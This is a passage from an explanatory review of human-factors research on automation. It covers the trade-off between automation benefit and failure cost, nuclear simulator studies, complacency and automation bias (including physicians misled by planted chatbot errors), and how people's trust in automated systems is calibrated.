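Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it does not follow that a hospital should buy the less automated system. The answer depends on how often the automation fails, how much it helps when it works and how much harm a failure does. If p is the probability of failure in each case, B the benefit when the system works and C the cost when it fails, the expected net benefit per case is

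(1 − p)B − pC

In a hypothetical example, there are two systems for ordering drugs. System A suggests a dose and a nurse checks it. It saves 2 minutes a case, and a failure takes 30 minutes to correct because the nurse knows the patient. System B chooses and delivers the dose. It saves 5 minutes a case, but a failure takes 400 minutes to correct because the staff first have to find out what the system has been doing, and for how long.

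| Failure rate | Net minutes saved per case, system A | Net minutes saved per case, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.36 | −3.10 |
| 1% | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 1.84 | 2.98 |

At a failure rate of 1%, A saves 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 30 = 1.68 minutes per case and B saves 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 400 = 0.95 minutes. So A is better, although B saves more than twice as much time in 99 cases out of 100. If both fail at the same rate p, they save equal time when 2(1 − p) − 30p = 5(1 − p) − 400p. This gives 373p = 3, so B is better only if the failure rate is below about 0.8%.

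A hospital could easily misjudge B. If B fails in 1% of cases, a trial with 100 patients has a 37% chance of including no failures, and B will then look like the obvious choice. The hospital would need a few thousand cases to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Minutes are also a poor unit when a failure can kill someone, and an average can make a rare disaster look like a small inconvenience.

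The meta-analysis doesn't give a designer the values for this formula, because ranks show that B and C both tend to rise with the degree of automation, but not by how much. C also depends on more than the degree of automation, because a person who can see what the system is doing may recover sooner. In a talk for NASA, Wickens asked whether a more transparent system might in this way be a "free lunch", improving recovery from failures without reducing the routine benefit.

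### The challenge from the nuclear simulator

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. In these four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and made no significant difference for air traffic controllers or another military group. None of the four found a significant loss of awareness, but one had only six participants and another had three in each condition, and studies that small often miss real effects. Only the study of controllers measured performance after a return to manual control. The controllers tended to do worse if they had been using an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = .14).

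*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a more demanding test, with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a whole nuclear plant. The data came from an experiment run in 2002 for other purposes. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures that ranged from manual to highly automated. The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not go on to the next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. Later, a plant disturbance and a reactor shutdown brought the relief system into action again, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve faced it a second and third time. Each crew went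 through four versions of this scenario, one at each degree of automation.

More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

Wickens and his co-authors replied that this was not a proper test because the automated procedures never failed. A valve failed, and the procedures were there to help the crew deal with such faults. They argued that nobody should expect a more capable assistant to make people worse at a job while it is still helping them do it. In their view, a proper test would have taken the procedures away without warning or had them recommend a wrong step. Some other defenders of the lumberjack effect disagree. For the crew, automation has failed if it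 stops because something it depends on has broken, and many real failures are like this.

Their argument about the awareness measure was stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and scored well if they agreed with experts. But an operator may know that a valve is important and not know whether it is open. By the time they gave the ratings, crews had also had plenty of time to work out what was wrong. The ratings were a cheaper replacement for an eye-tracking measure that Jamieson and Skraaning's research programme had used previously. Scores on that measure correlated with those from a freeze-and-question test, with a magnitude of about 0.5. This gives some reason to take the ratings seriously, but the correlation was found for the eye-tracking measure, not for the ratings themselves.

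Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off even if there was one. They doubted that eight crews were enough to find a difference in how people handled the failure. And they thought the published conclusions gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of more out-of-the-loop difficulties with the more automated procedures.

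The two researchers stood by their conclusions in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To address the question of sample size, they added comparable data from two more scenarios and calculated that the enlarged analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, a figure that depends on the effect size assumed. They again found no sign that the degree of automation affected response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They did not think the operators' opinions were enough to support the theory, since people may dislike automation simply because it is new to them.

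The experiment also had the first-failure problem, because every crew dealt with a stuck valve four times and only the first could have surprised them.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four of their nuclear simulator studies. In one, an earlier experiment with automated procedures, people worked more efficiently with more automation in normal conditions (p < .014), but the degree of automation had no effect on their workload, their awareness or how they handled failures. However, most of the participants were engineers working alone, and using the procedures was optional. In another study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the data for times when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but after plant experts examined them, the expected harm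 to performance did not appear.

The fourth study found a more basic problem, which is that it can be hard to say how automated a situation is. The researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by counting how often and for how long the plant's controllers, protections and automatic programs acted, and how often operators did the work by hand. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on which counts they used. In the laboratory, an experimenter defines the degrees of automation. But if experts on a real plant cannot say which of two situations is more automated, they can make little use of a law about the effects of more automation, even if it is true.

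The lumberjack effect has been found mostly among students, and the simulator studies show that it is not strong enough to appear reliably among professionals. They do not rule it out in complex work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it applies to real workplaces is an open question.

### What counts as a failure?

The argument about the stuck valve grew into a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only a sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function, which is easy to stage in an experiment. The broad one covers anything the automation does that people did not expect, so researchers can call almost any bad outcome a failure.

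Researchers have proposed three types of automation failure. An elementary failure is one in which a component stops working, such as an infusion pump's motor. In a systemic failure, the pump itself works but delivers too much of a drug because a faulty sensor gives a falsely low blood pressure reading. An interaction breakdown is a mismatch between the design and the person using it, such as when a pump changes mode without showing this clearly. A nurse can notice at a glance that a pump has stopped, but may have no reason to doubt one with a faulty sensor until the patient's condition changes.

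Fifteen commentaries followed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to broaden the idea further by placing failures within a system of several people and machines. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification based on a well-known distinction between skilled habits, rules and reasoning from knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argued instead that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, because accidents also happen when automation performs exactly as its designers intended.

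The most useful contribution to the original dispute was probably a review of automated-driving studies. It sorted 93 failure events into the proposed types and found that only two studies had used systemic failures, in which the automation acts on false information as though it were correct. So researchers know a fair amount about how drivers react to a few kinds of failure, but very little about how they react to this one. The type of failure may still make no difference to how people respond. Critics objected that nobody had shown it does, and Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this and said they were testing systemic failures with nuclear operators.

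### How much should designers automate?

One long-standing answer is to automate a task to an intermediate degree, so that people have enough to do to stay in the loop. Endsley and Kiris took this view after their navigation experiment. Kaber later found, in a control task like the one with the coloured boxes, that low and intermediate degrees of automation gave better performance and awareness than either manual control or full automation. The meta-analysis counts against any general rule of this kind, because the team found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without extra risk. Each increase in automation seemed to add some.

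"Intermediate" is also a vague instruction. It covers both a system that plans a treatment for a nurse to carry out and one that carries out the nurse's plan, and the evidence suggests that these are very different. In the coloured-box experiment, adding help with planning made the students' results worse. In a simulation of air traffic control, which Kaber and colleagues also describe, performance fell significantly when automation began predicting conflicts between aircraft and advising on clearances, especially at high levels of automation. The meta-analysts similarly advised that people should keep some part in deciding and acting where a failed takeover would be serious.

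Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI systems meant only to advise people often automate the decision instead, which turns the person into a passive supervisor who may reflect and learn less. They offer this as an argument, not an experimental result.

Adaptive automation varies how much of the task it does, so the person gets help when busy but still practises the task at quiet times. Several experiments from the 1990s found that people monitored and tracked better with adaptive automation than with fixed automation or none. In another experiment, experienced air traffic controllers handled simulated airport arrivals with a computer that could plan descents. Their workload rose less when the computer helped only in heavy traffic than when it helped all the time or never.

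Kaber and colleagues tested which stage of a task best suits adaptive automation, in which a machine does part of the work only some of the time. They gave 40 students a simplified version of air traffic control along with a gauge to monitor. The automated stage varied between students: collecting information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying out actions. Adaptive automation worked better than fully manual control, but people adapted to it more easily when it collected information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. Carrying out actions is the last stage, so the result does not fit a simple rule that automating later stages is worse. It fits better with the idea that people have trouble when a machine handles analysis and decisions for them, and perhaps more trouble when it does so only some of the time.

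This experiment tested students on a simplified task, and the paper notes a weakness in the whole approach, which is that automation that comes and goes is in a sense unreliable. If a system takes over a nurse's patient without making that clear, she may repeat a dose it has already given, or assume it has given one when it has not.

Young and Stanton (2023) argue in *To automate or not to automate* that a person should stay in active control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability, and that the machine should then take over completely. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle. They say "anything in between only causes problems", because people come to depend on a system that handles nearly everything and then have to take over at the worst moment. They expect that cars won't meet this standard for several decades.

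In the meantime, Young and Stanton would use the same technology to inform people. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. One argument for it was that more than a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions, which they take as a sign that drivers find it hard to judge relative speed. The car could instead use its sensors to show drivers the gap and how fast it is closing, and leave the driving to them. Better brake lights might also help.

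The paper is a short review with no new experiment, and it allows many exceptions. It accepts automation that handles a small sub-task, such as traction control, acts faster than a person could, or waits in the background for an emergency. It also accepts that even slightly safer automated cars might save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but it questions whether such estimates allow for the problems people have with automation.

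The principle is too strict as a general rule. Perfect reliability means a p of zero, but in the invented example system A was worth having at any failure rate below about 6%. If the hospital had waited for a perfect system, it would have lost that benefit for years. The principle makes most sense for something like system B, where a failure is very harmful and people are unlikely to catch it. It also allows some automation, since a display that measures the gap to the next car and warns the driver automates the first two stages. In practice, then, Young and Stanton would let machines collect and analyse information and leave the choice of action to people, which is close to what the meta-analysts recommended for work where a failed takeover would be serious.

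## Why do people miss the mistakes of systems they supervise?

People miss a system's mistakes mainly because they are paying attention to something else when the evidence appears. Sometimes they look at the evidence without taking it in, or notice it but decide that the system must be right. For dangerous work, the meta-analysts recommended leaving the final decision to a person. But if that person is a nurse approving a dose, this protects the patient only if the nurse also looks at the information that would show the dose is wrong.

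### Too busy to watch

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of them, and the participants had to catch the rest. The share it detected stayed either low or high for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

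After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed at a constant level were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied. One plausible reason is that people keep having cause to check a routine when its performance changes, but get used to leaving a steady one alone.

When the researchers gave people only the monitoring task, those people detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the boredom of a long watch, which Mackworth had studied, can't explain why the busy participants missed them. Those participants had stopped looking often enough because steering and fuel needed their attention too.

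### Missing what the aid misses, and doing what it says

A system that gives instructions can also lead people into errors they would not have made alone. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this by comparing people with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever they passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

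| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the others. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total. Skitka's discussion says the aided group got 65% of the unannounced events right, but the reported average of 2.44 misses works out at 59%, and only that figure fits the total.)

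Students without the aid did better on the six unannounced events than on the 88 ordinary ones, probably because the scoring was more lenient. Any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, while ordinary events required the correct press. The same rules applied to students with and without the aid, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, although Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, wrote that the results should set off alarm bells about cockpit design. A student who simply obeyed the aid would have got 88 events right, more than the average student working without it. The aid made people more accurate on the events it could handle and much less accurate on the other 12, the only ones where human supervision was needed.

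Pilots have made similar errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tail. Pilots with a decision aid made considerably more correct decisions than pilots without one when the aid was right, but fewer when it was wrong. They often followed its wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information harmed performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the kind of icing.

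### One explanation for both errors

Researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator whose attention is on other work won't notice a fault the system fails to flag. She may also accept a wrong diagnosis from the system because her attention is elsewhere and she doesn't check the readings that contradict it. On this account, automation bias involves more than giving the system's advice too much weight, because people often have no contrary evidence in mind to weigh against it.

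The best support comes from experiments in which researchers recorded what people looked at before accepting advice. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an aid diagnosed its faults. The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis stayed hidden until participants clicked on them, so researchers could log each check. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of participants, depending on the study, accepted the aid's diagnosis when it was wrong. Those participants had generally not verified its diagnoses properly. Only a minority of the participants who had checked all the necessary readings made the error.

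Lack of checking can't explain that minority's mistakes. Manzey and colleagues concluded from their second experiment that people follow wrong advice for three reasons. A nurse who approves a wrong dose, for example, may not have opened the patient's chart, may have read it and decided that the system knew better, or may have looked at the patient's weight without registering that the dose was far too high for it.

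Afterwards, people can misremember what they saw. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who asks a crew what they checked could therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

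The attention account also suggests that designers can't avoid the problem by building systems that only give advice. In their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended repairs and one that carried them out once the student agreed. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, and their strength did not depend on the degree of automation. Only the most automated aid made it harder to go back to manual work. The finding on bias differs from the result with the pilots, so it is still unclear whether recommendations produce more bias than diagnoses.

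### When is it sensible to check less?

Some of what researchers call complacency may be good judgement. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault does not show that someone was checking too little. Nobody can watch everything all the time, and it makes sense to spend less time checking equipment that rarely fails.

A simple model shows how often a nurse should look in on an infusion pump. Suppose each check takes k minutes, the pump develops f faults per hour, and an hour of undetected fault does as much harm as losing h minutes of work. If she checks every T hours, checking takes k/T minutes per hour. A fault begins on average halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours before she finds it. The total cost per hour is

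k/T + fhT/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2k / fh)

A nurse supervising a pump should check it once an hour if each check takes one minute, a fault occurs once in 100 hours, and each hour a fault goes undetected leads to 200 minutes of lost time. If a second pump has a fault only once in 400 hours, checking it every two hours is enough. Checking every two hours is therefore complacent with the first pump but not with the second. Even a nurse who keeps to the right interval will miss some brief faults. If a fault lasts 15 minutes and she looks once an hour, she has a one-in-four chance of seeing it. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds.

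To tell complacency from sensible sampling, researchers have to set the failure rate and the costs of checking and of missing a fault, and make sure participants know them. They could set the costs by paying people for accuracy and deducting some of that pay for each check. They also have to calculate the best rate of checking beforehand and record each check, not just the faults people catch, since the number caught depends partly on luck. If they give different groups different failure rates, they can see whether people adjust their checking by the right amount. They should also ask people how reliable they think the system is, because someone who checks too little may be misinformed rather than inattentive.

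Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed that constant reliability makes people miss more of a system's mistakes. But they compared groups only with each other, not with a standard for how much people should check, so they did not show that anyone checked too little. The life-support experiments come closer because they recorded the checks. However, they compared those checks with complete verification, which is a stricter standard than sensible sampling because checking everything is not always worth the time.

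The objection is less convincing for the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment. The aid named the event, so students knew exactly when and where to look, and the gauges were on the same screen. On average, students underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. They also don't seem to have been saving their attention for something more important, since they were no better at the joystick task than students without the aid and found the work just as difficult.

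The students, however, were taking part for course credit and lost nothing by making a mistake, so putting little effort into a simulated flight may have been a sensible choice. Their behavior doesn't show that pilots would check as little when a mistake could be fatal, although pilots also followed bad advice in the icing experiment.

### The automation conundrum

If people check reliable systems less, some of the benefit of greater reliability disappears. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley used the term "automation conundrum" for the problem that the more reliable and capable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over when it fails.

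| | Mistakes in 10,000 cases | Caught by the overseer | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that errs in 5% of cases | 500 | 450 (90%) | 50 (0.5% of cases) |
| System that errs in 1% of cases | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 (0.6% of cases) |

The better system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but more mistakes reach patients. In this example, the hospital benefits from the better system only if staff still catch more than half of its mistakes.

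Endsley's claim is about the direction in which people change as a system becomes more reliable, and it doesn't imply that the results will always be worse. In the pump model, if a nurse checks at the best interval, undetected faults do one minute's worth of harm per hour when they occur once in 100 hours, and half a minute's worth when they occur once in 400. Making the pump four times as reliable halves the harm rather than quartering it, because she rightly checks less often.

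Some checks are all or nothing, as when a doctor either reviews a drug order or signs it unread. Once the system rarely makes mistakes, she may decide that reviewing orders isn't worth the time and stop altogether. More mistakes could then get through than when the system was worse but she reviewed every order. Reviewing takes the doctor's time, while a mistake mostly harms the patient, so skipping reviews may make sense for the doctor but not for the hospital.

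There is good evidence that people watch reliable systems less, but little about what share of mistakes they would catch if a system almost never made any. That share is difficult to measure because, if a system errs once in 1,000 cases, each participant has to work through about 1,000 cases to meet one mistake. Laboratory aids usually fail far more often. Skitka's, for example, failed on 12 of 100 events.

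### Doctors and chatbots

Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because a chatbot's wrong diagnosis can be as well written as a correct one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians and left it unchanged for the rest. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted the advice.

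Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

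These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The researchers planted the errors, so the result depends less on how good ChatGPT-4o was than on how doctors respond when a chatbot is wrong. But the advice was wrong in half the cases, far more often than a useful system's would be, and doctors might behave differently if they met one error in 50 cases.

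The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it shows only that doctors do worse with partly wrong advice than with sound advice, not that they do worse than they would have done alone. The partly wrong advice would have helped on balance if unaided physicians would have scored 65%, but harmed if they would have scored 80%. Skitka's experiment could distinguish between these possibilities because half of the students had no aid.

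*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a classroom exercise in which 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they used a chatbot. Their accuracy improved, but no comparison group reconsidered the case without AI, so the improvement might have come at least partly from thinking about the case a second time.

Some groups of doctors are more vulnerable to bad AI advice than others. In 2026 Orson Xu and colleagues published a study of nearly 800 people who judged skin conditions with an AI tool. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that primary care physicians stayed about as accurate when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. Experience may have protected the physicians, since they could compare the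 explanation with what they already knew. But wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, who also had medical degrees. The two studies used different tasks and tools, so they do not show how much experience a doctor needs to be safe from bad advice.

### What reduces the errors?

Telling people to check has done very little. Skitka tested this with 144 students who did the same flying task, alone or in pairs. In training, some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some learned that they must, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

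The "Verify" prompt had no effect. Out of six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.84 if they knew they could check, 3.31 if they knew they must, and 2.59 if they had learned about the errors. Only the last group did significantly better. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results support them if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But teaching students about the errors did reduce the number they followed by about a third.

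None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Perhaps students who knew about the danger could use each instruction as a reminder to check, but had no reminder when the aid gave no instruction.

Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone, either, although two people who watched independently and each missed 31% of the unannounced events would both miss only about 10% of them. One reason may be that the second student also had to do a page of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. Two nurses who both sign for a dose may each assume that the other has read the chart, so the second signature adds little unless each nurse does a separate check.

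When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this afterwards by comparing pilots who already differed, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Skitka similarly found that students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the task followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of .66).

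Letting people experience failures during training looks more promising. In the life-support studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of good performance did. This may be partly because people who experience a failure see what it looks like when the aid is wrong, which they don't learn from a warning. Such training may make people trust the system less, which is useful only if they trusted it too much before.

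People can also make their own judgement before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues found that both laypeople and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. The Columbia account gives no figure for this effect, so it is unclear how many errors a hospital could avoid by changing the order. The method addresses the attention problem because a doctor has to look at the evidence to form an opinion. But it also takes longer, and people use AI advisers partly to save time.

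In continuous work such as flying, adaptive automation hands the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency.

The newest remedy uses other AI systems to direct the doctor's attention. In June 2026 the team behind the trial in Pakistan released a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians trained in AI use diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a red, amber or green light rating the advice. The researchers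 derived these ratings from the average of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The gain is an average over sound and flawed advice, so it does not show by itself whether physicians rejected more errors or made better use of good advice. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so either could have produced most of the improvement.

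Ratings from other models are also a form of automation, and doctors may depend on them as they did on the original advice. The ratings work only if the other models recognise the mistake. Three models may easily spot an error that researchers planted in another model's answer, but language models can also share mistakes because they learn from similar text. A wrong diagnosis would then get a green rating, giving a busy doctor another reason not to check the chart.

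## What makes people trust a system too much or too little?

People trust a system too much or too little because they judge it on limited evidence, such as its reputation, its appearance, their first experience of it and the few errors they happen to see. Trust also only partly determines whether they rely on the system. A nurse may trust an infusion pump but still set doses by hand because she trusts herself more.

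### Trust, use and trustworthiness

The standard account comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which takes research on trust between people and applies it to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Trust therefore differs from use, which is a behaviour, and from trustworthiness, which is how well the system does its job.

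In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and that intention may or may not lead to use. Suppose a nurse believes that a pump rarely makes mistakes, trusts it and intends to use it. If her patient suddenly gets worse and the pump takes four minutes to set up, she may inject the drug herself. Someone who recorded only what she did might wrongly conclude that she distrusted the pump.

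Trusting a system more or less than it deserves can cause problems. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of their benefit.

### What trust is based on, and how well it fits

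Lee and See identified three bases of trust. Performance is what the system does, including its record. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. A doctor might trust a diagnostic system because it has usually been right, because she understands how it weighs blood tests, or because its designers built it for patients like hers. If they built it for adults, its record gives her little reason to trust it with a child.

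One early theory held that trust in a machine grows as it does in a romance, from predictability to dependability and finally to faith. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found the reverse in 1996, with faith mattering most at the start. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated that study with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See's explanation is that trust develops in no fixed order and depends on whatever information people have. For example, someone who has read a description of a system but never used it can only go by its stated purpose.

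Besides calibration, Lee and See considered the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a pump's reliability falls from 95% to 60% and a nurse's trust falls only from 8 to 7 out of 10, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether she trusts particular functions at particular times, or the whole system all the time. She might have good reason to trust the pump's motor but not its dose calculator, or the calculator except when a sensor is loose.

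Trust can be calibrated to a system's overall accuracy and still be too high or too low for particular kinds of cases. In a hypothetical example, a diagnostic aid is right in 90% of common cases and 50% of rare ones. A doctor who has seen only its overall record expects it to be right 86% of the time in every case, and so trusts it slightly too little on common cases and far too much on rare ones.

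| Cases | Aid is right | Doctor alone is right | Doctor expects the aid to be right | Error in her trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common | 810 (90%) | 720 (80%) | 86% | 4 points too low |
| 100 rare | 50 (50%) | 70 (70%) | 86% | 36 points too high |
| All 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 790 (79%) | 86% | None |

Her trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated on average but far too high on rare cases. If she always follows it, she gets 860 cases right. If she follows it on common cases and uses her own judgement on rare ones, she gets 810 + 70 = 880 right. Raising or lowering her trust equally for all cases would not achieve this, and she can do it only if she recognises which cases are rare.

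Underuse is the worse mistake here. A doctor who ignores the aid gets 790 cases right, 90 fewer than with the best policy, while one who always follows it gets 860, only 20 fewer. The best policy also depends on the doctor's own accuracy. If she were right on only 40% of rare cases, she should follow the aid on those too.

### Faults at the juice plant

In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by Moray, Lee (1992) studied how people weigh trust in a machine against confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray published the work in papers in 1992 and 1994. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and one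 subsystem failed periodically under either kind of control. After each session, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

Trust fell after a fault and recovered over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern with a first-order differential equation, which means that the effect of a single fault fades exponentially. If a fault lowers trust by D points, the loss remaining after t trials is

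D × e^(−t/τ)

where τ is a time constant that shows how quickly trust responds. With invented values of D = 40 and τ = 3, trust would still be about 15 points down after three trials and 5 points down after six. This describes a passing fault. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

Trust did not recover fully even when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest that this may be because operators who had gone back to manual control could no longer see how well the controller was working. Too much trust can also persist, because people who trust a system check it less often and miss some of its faults.

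In the plant studies, a fault in one controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one, probably because operators can correct for an error they expect. False alarms can also have a lasting effect on trust.

Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in the controller exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't. A senior nurse who rates her trust in a pump at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 9 would therefore set the dose by hand. A new nurse who rates them at 5 and 3 would use the pump, even though she trusts it less than the senior nurse does.

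A statistical model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. That figure does not measure the effect of trust alone, because the model also included each person's general preference for manual or automatic control and their tendency to carry on as before. Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control within a session, even after it failed. A model could therefore be fairly accurate just by predicting that people would not switch.

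*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found more support for the idea that people's use of automation is related to the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence. The relationship appeared in all three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. Making the warehouse task harder did not lead people to use the automation more, but it did not lower their self-confidence either.

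### Why people reject an aid that is better than they are

Self-confidence can make people refuse good help. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of countryside, each for three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. After deciding whether they had seen one, the students saw a computer aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students told that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

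The students may have had little financial reason to choose the aid. Someone who was right 80% of the time would expect to earn $4.00, and choosing an aid that was right 90% of the time would raise this to $4.50. Some students might have been happy to give up 50 cents to be judged on their own work. In one of the experiments, only 23% of participants said they made their choice because they trusted themselves more than the aid.

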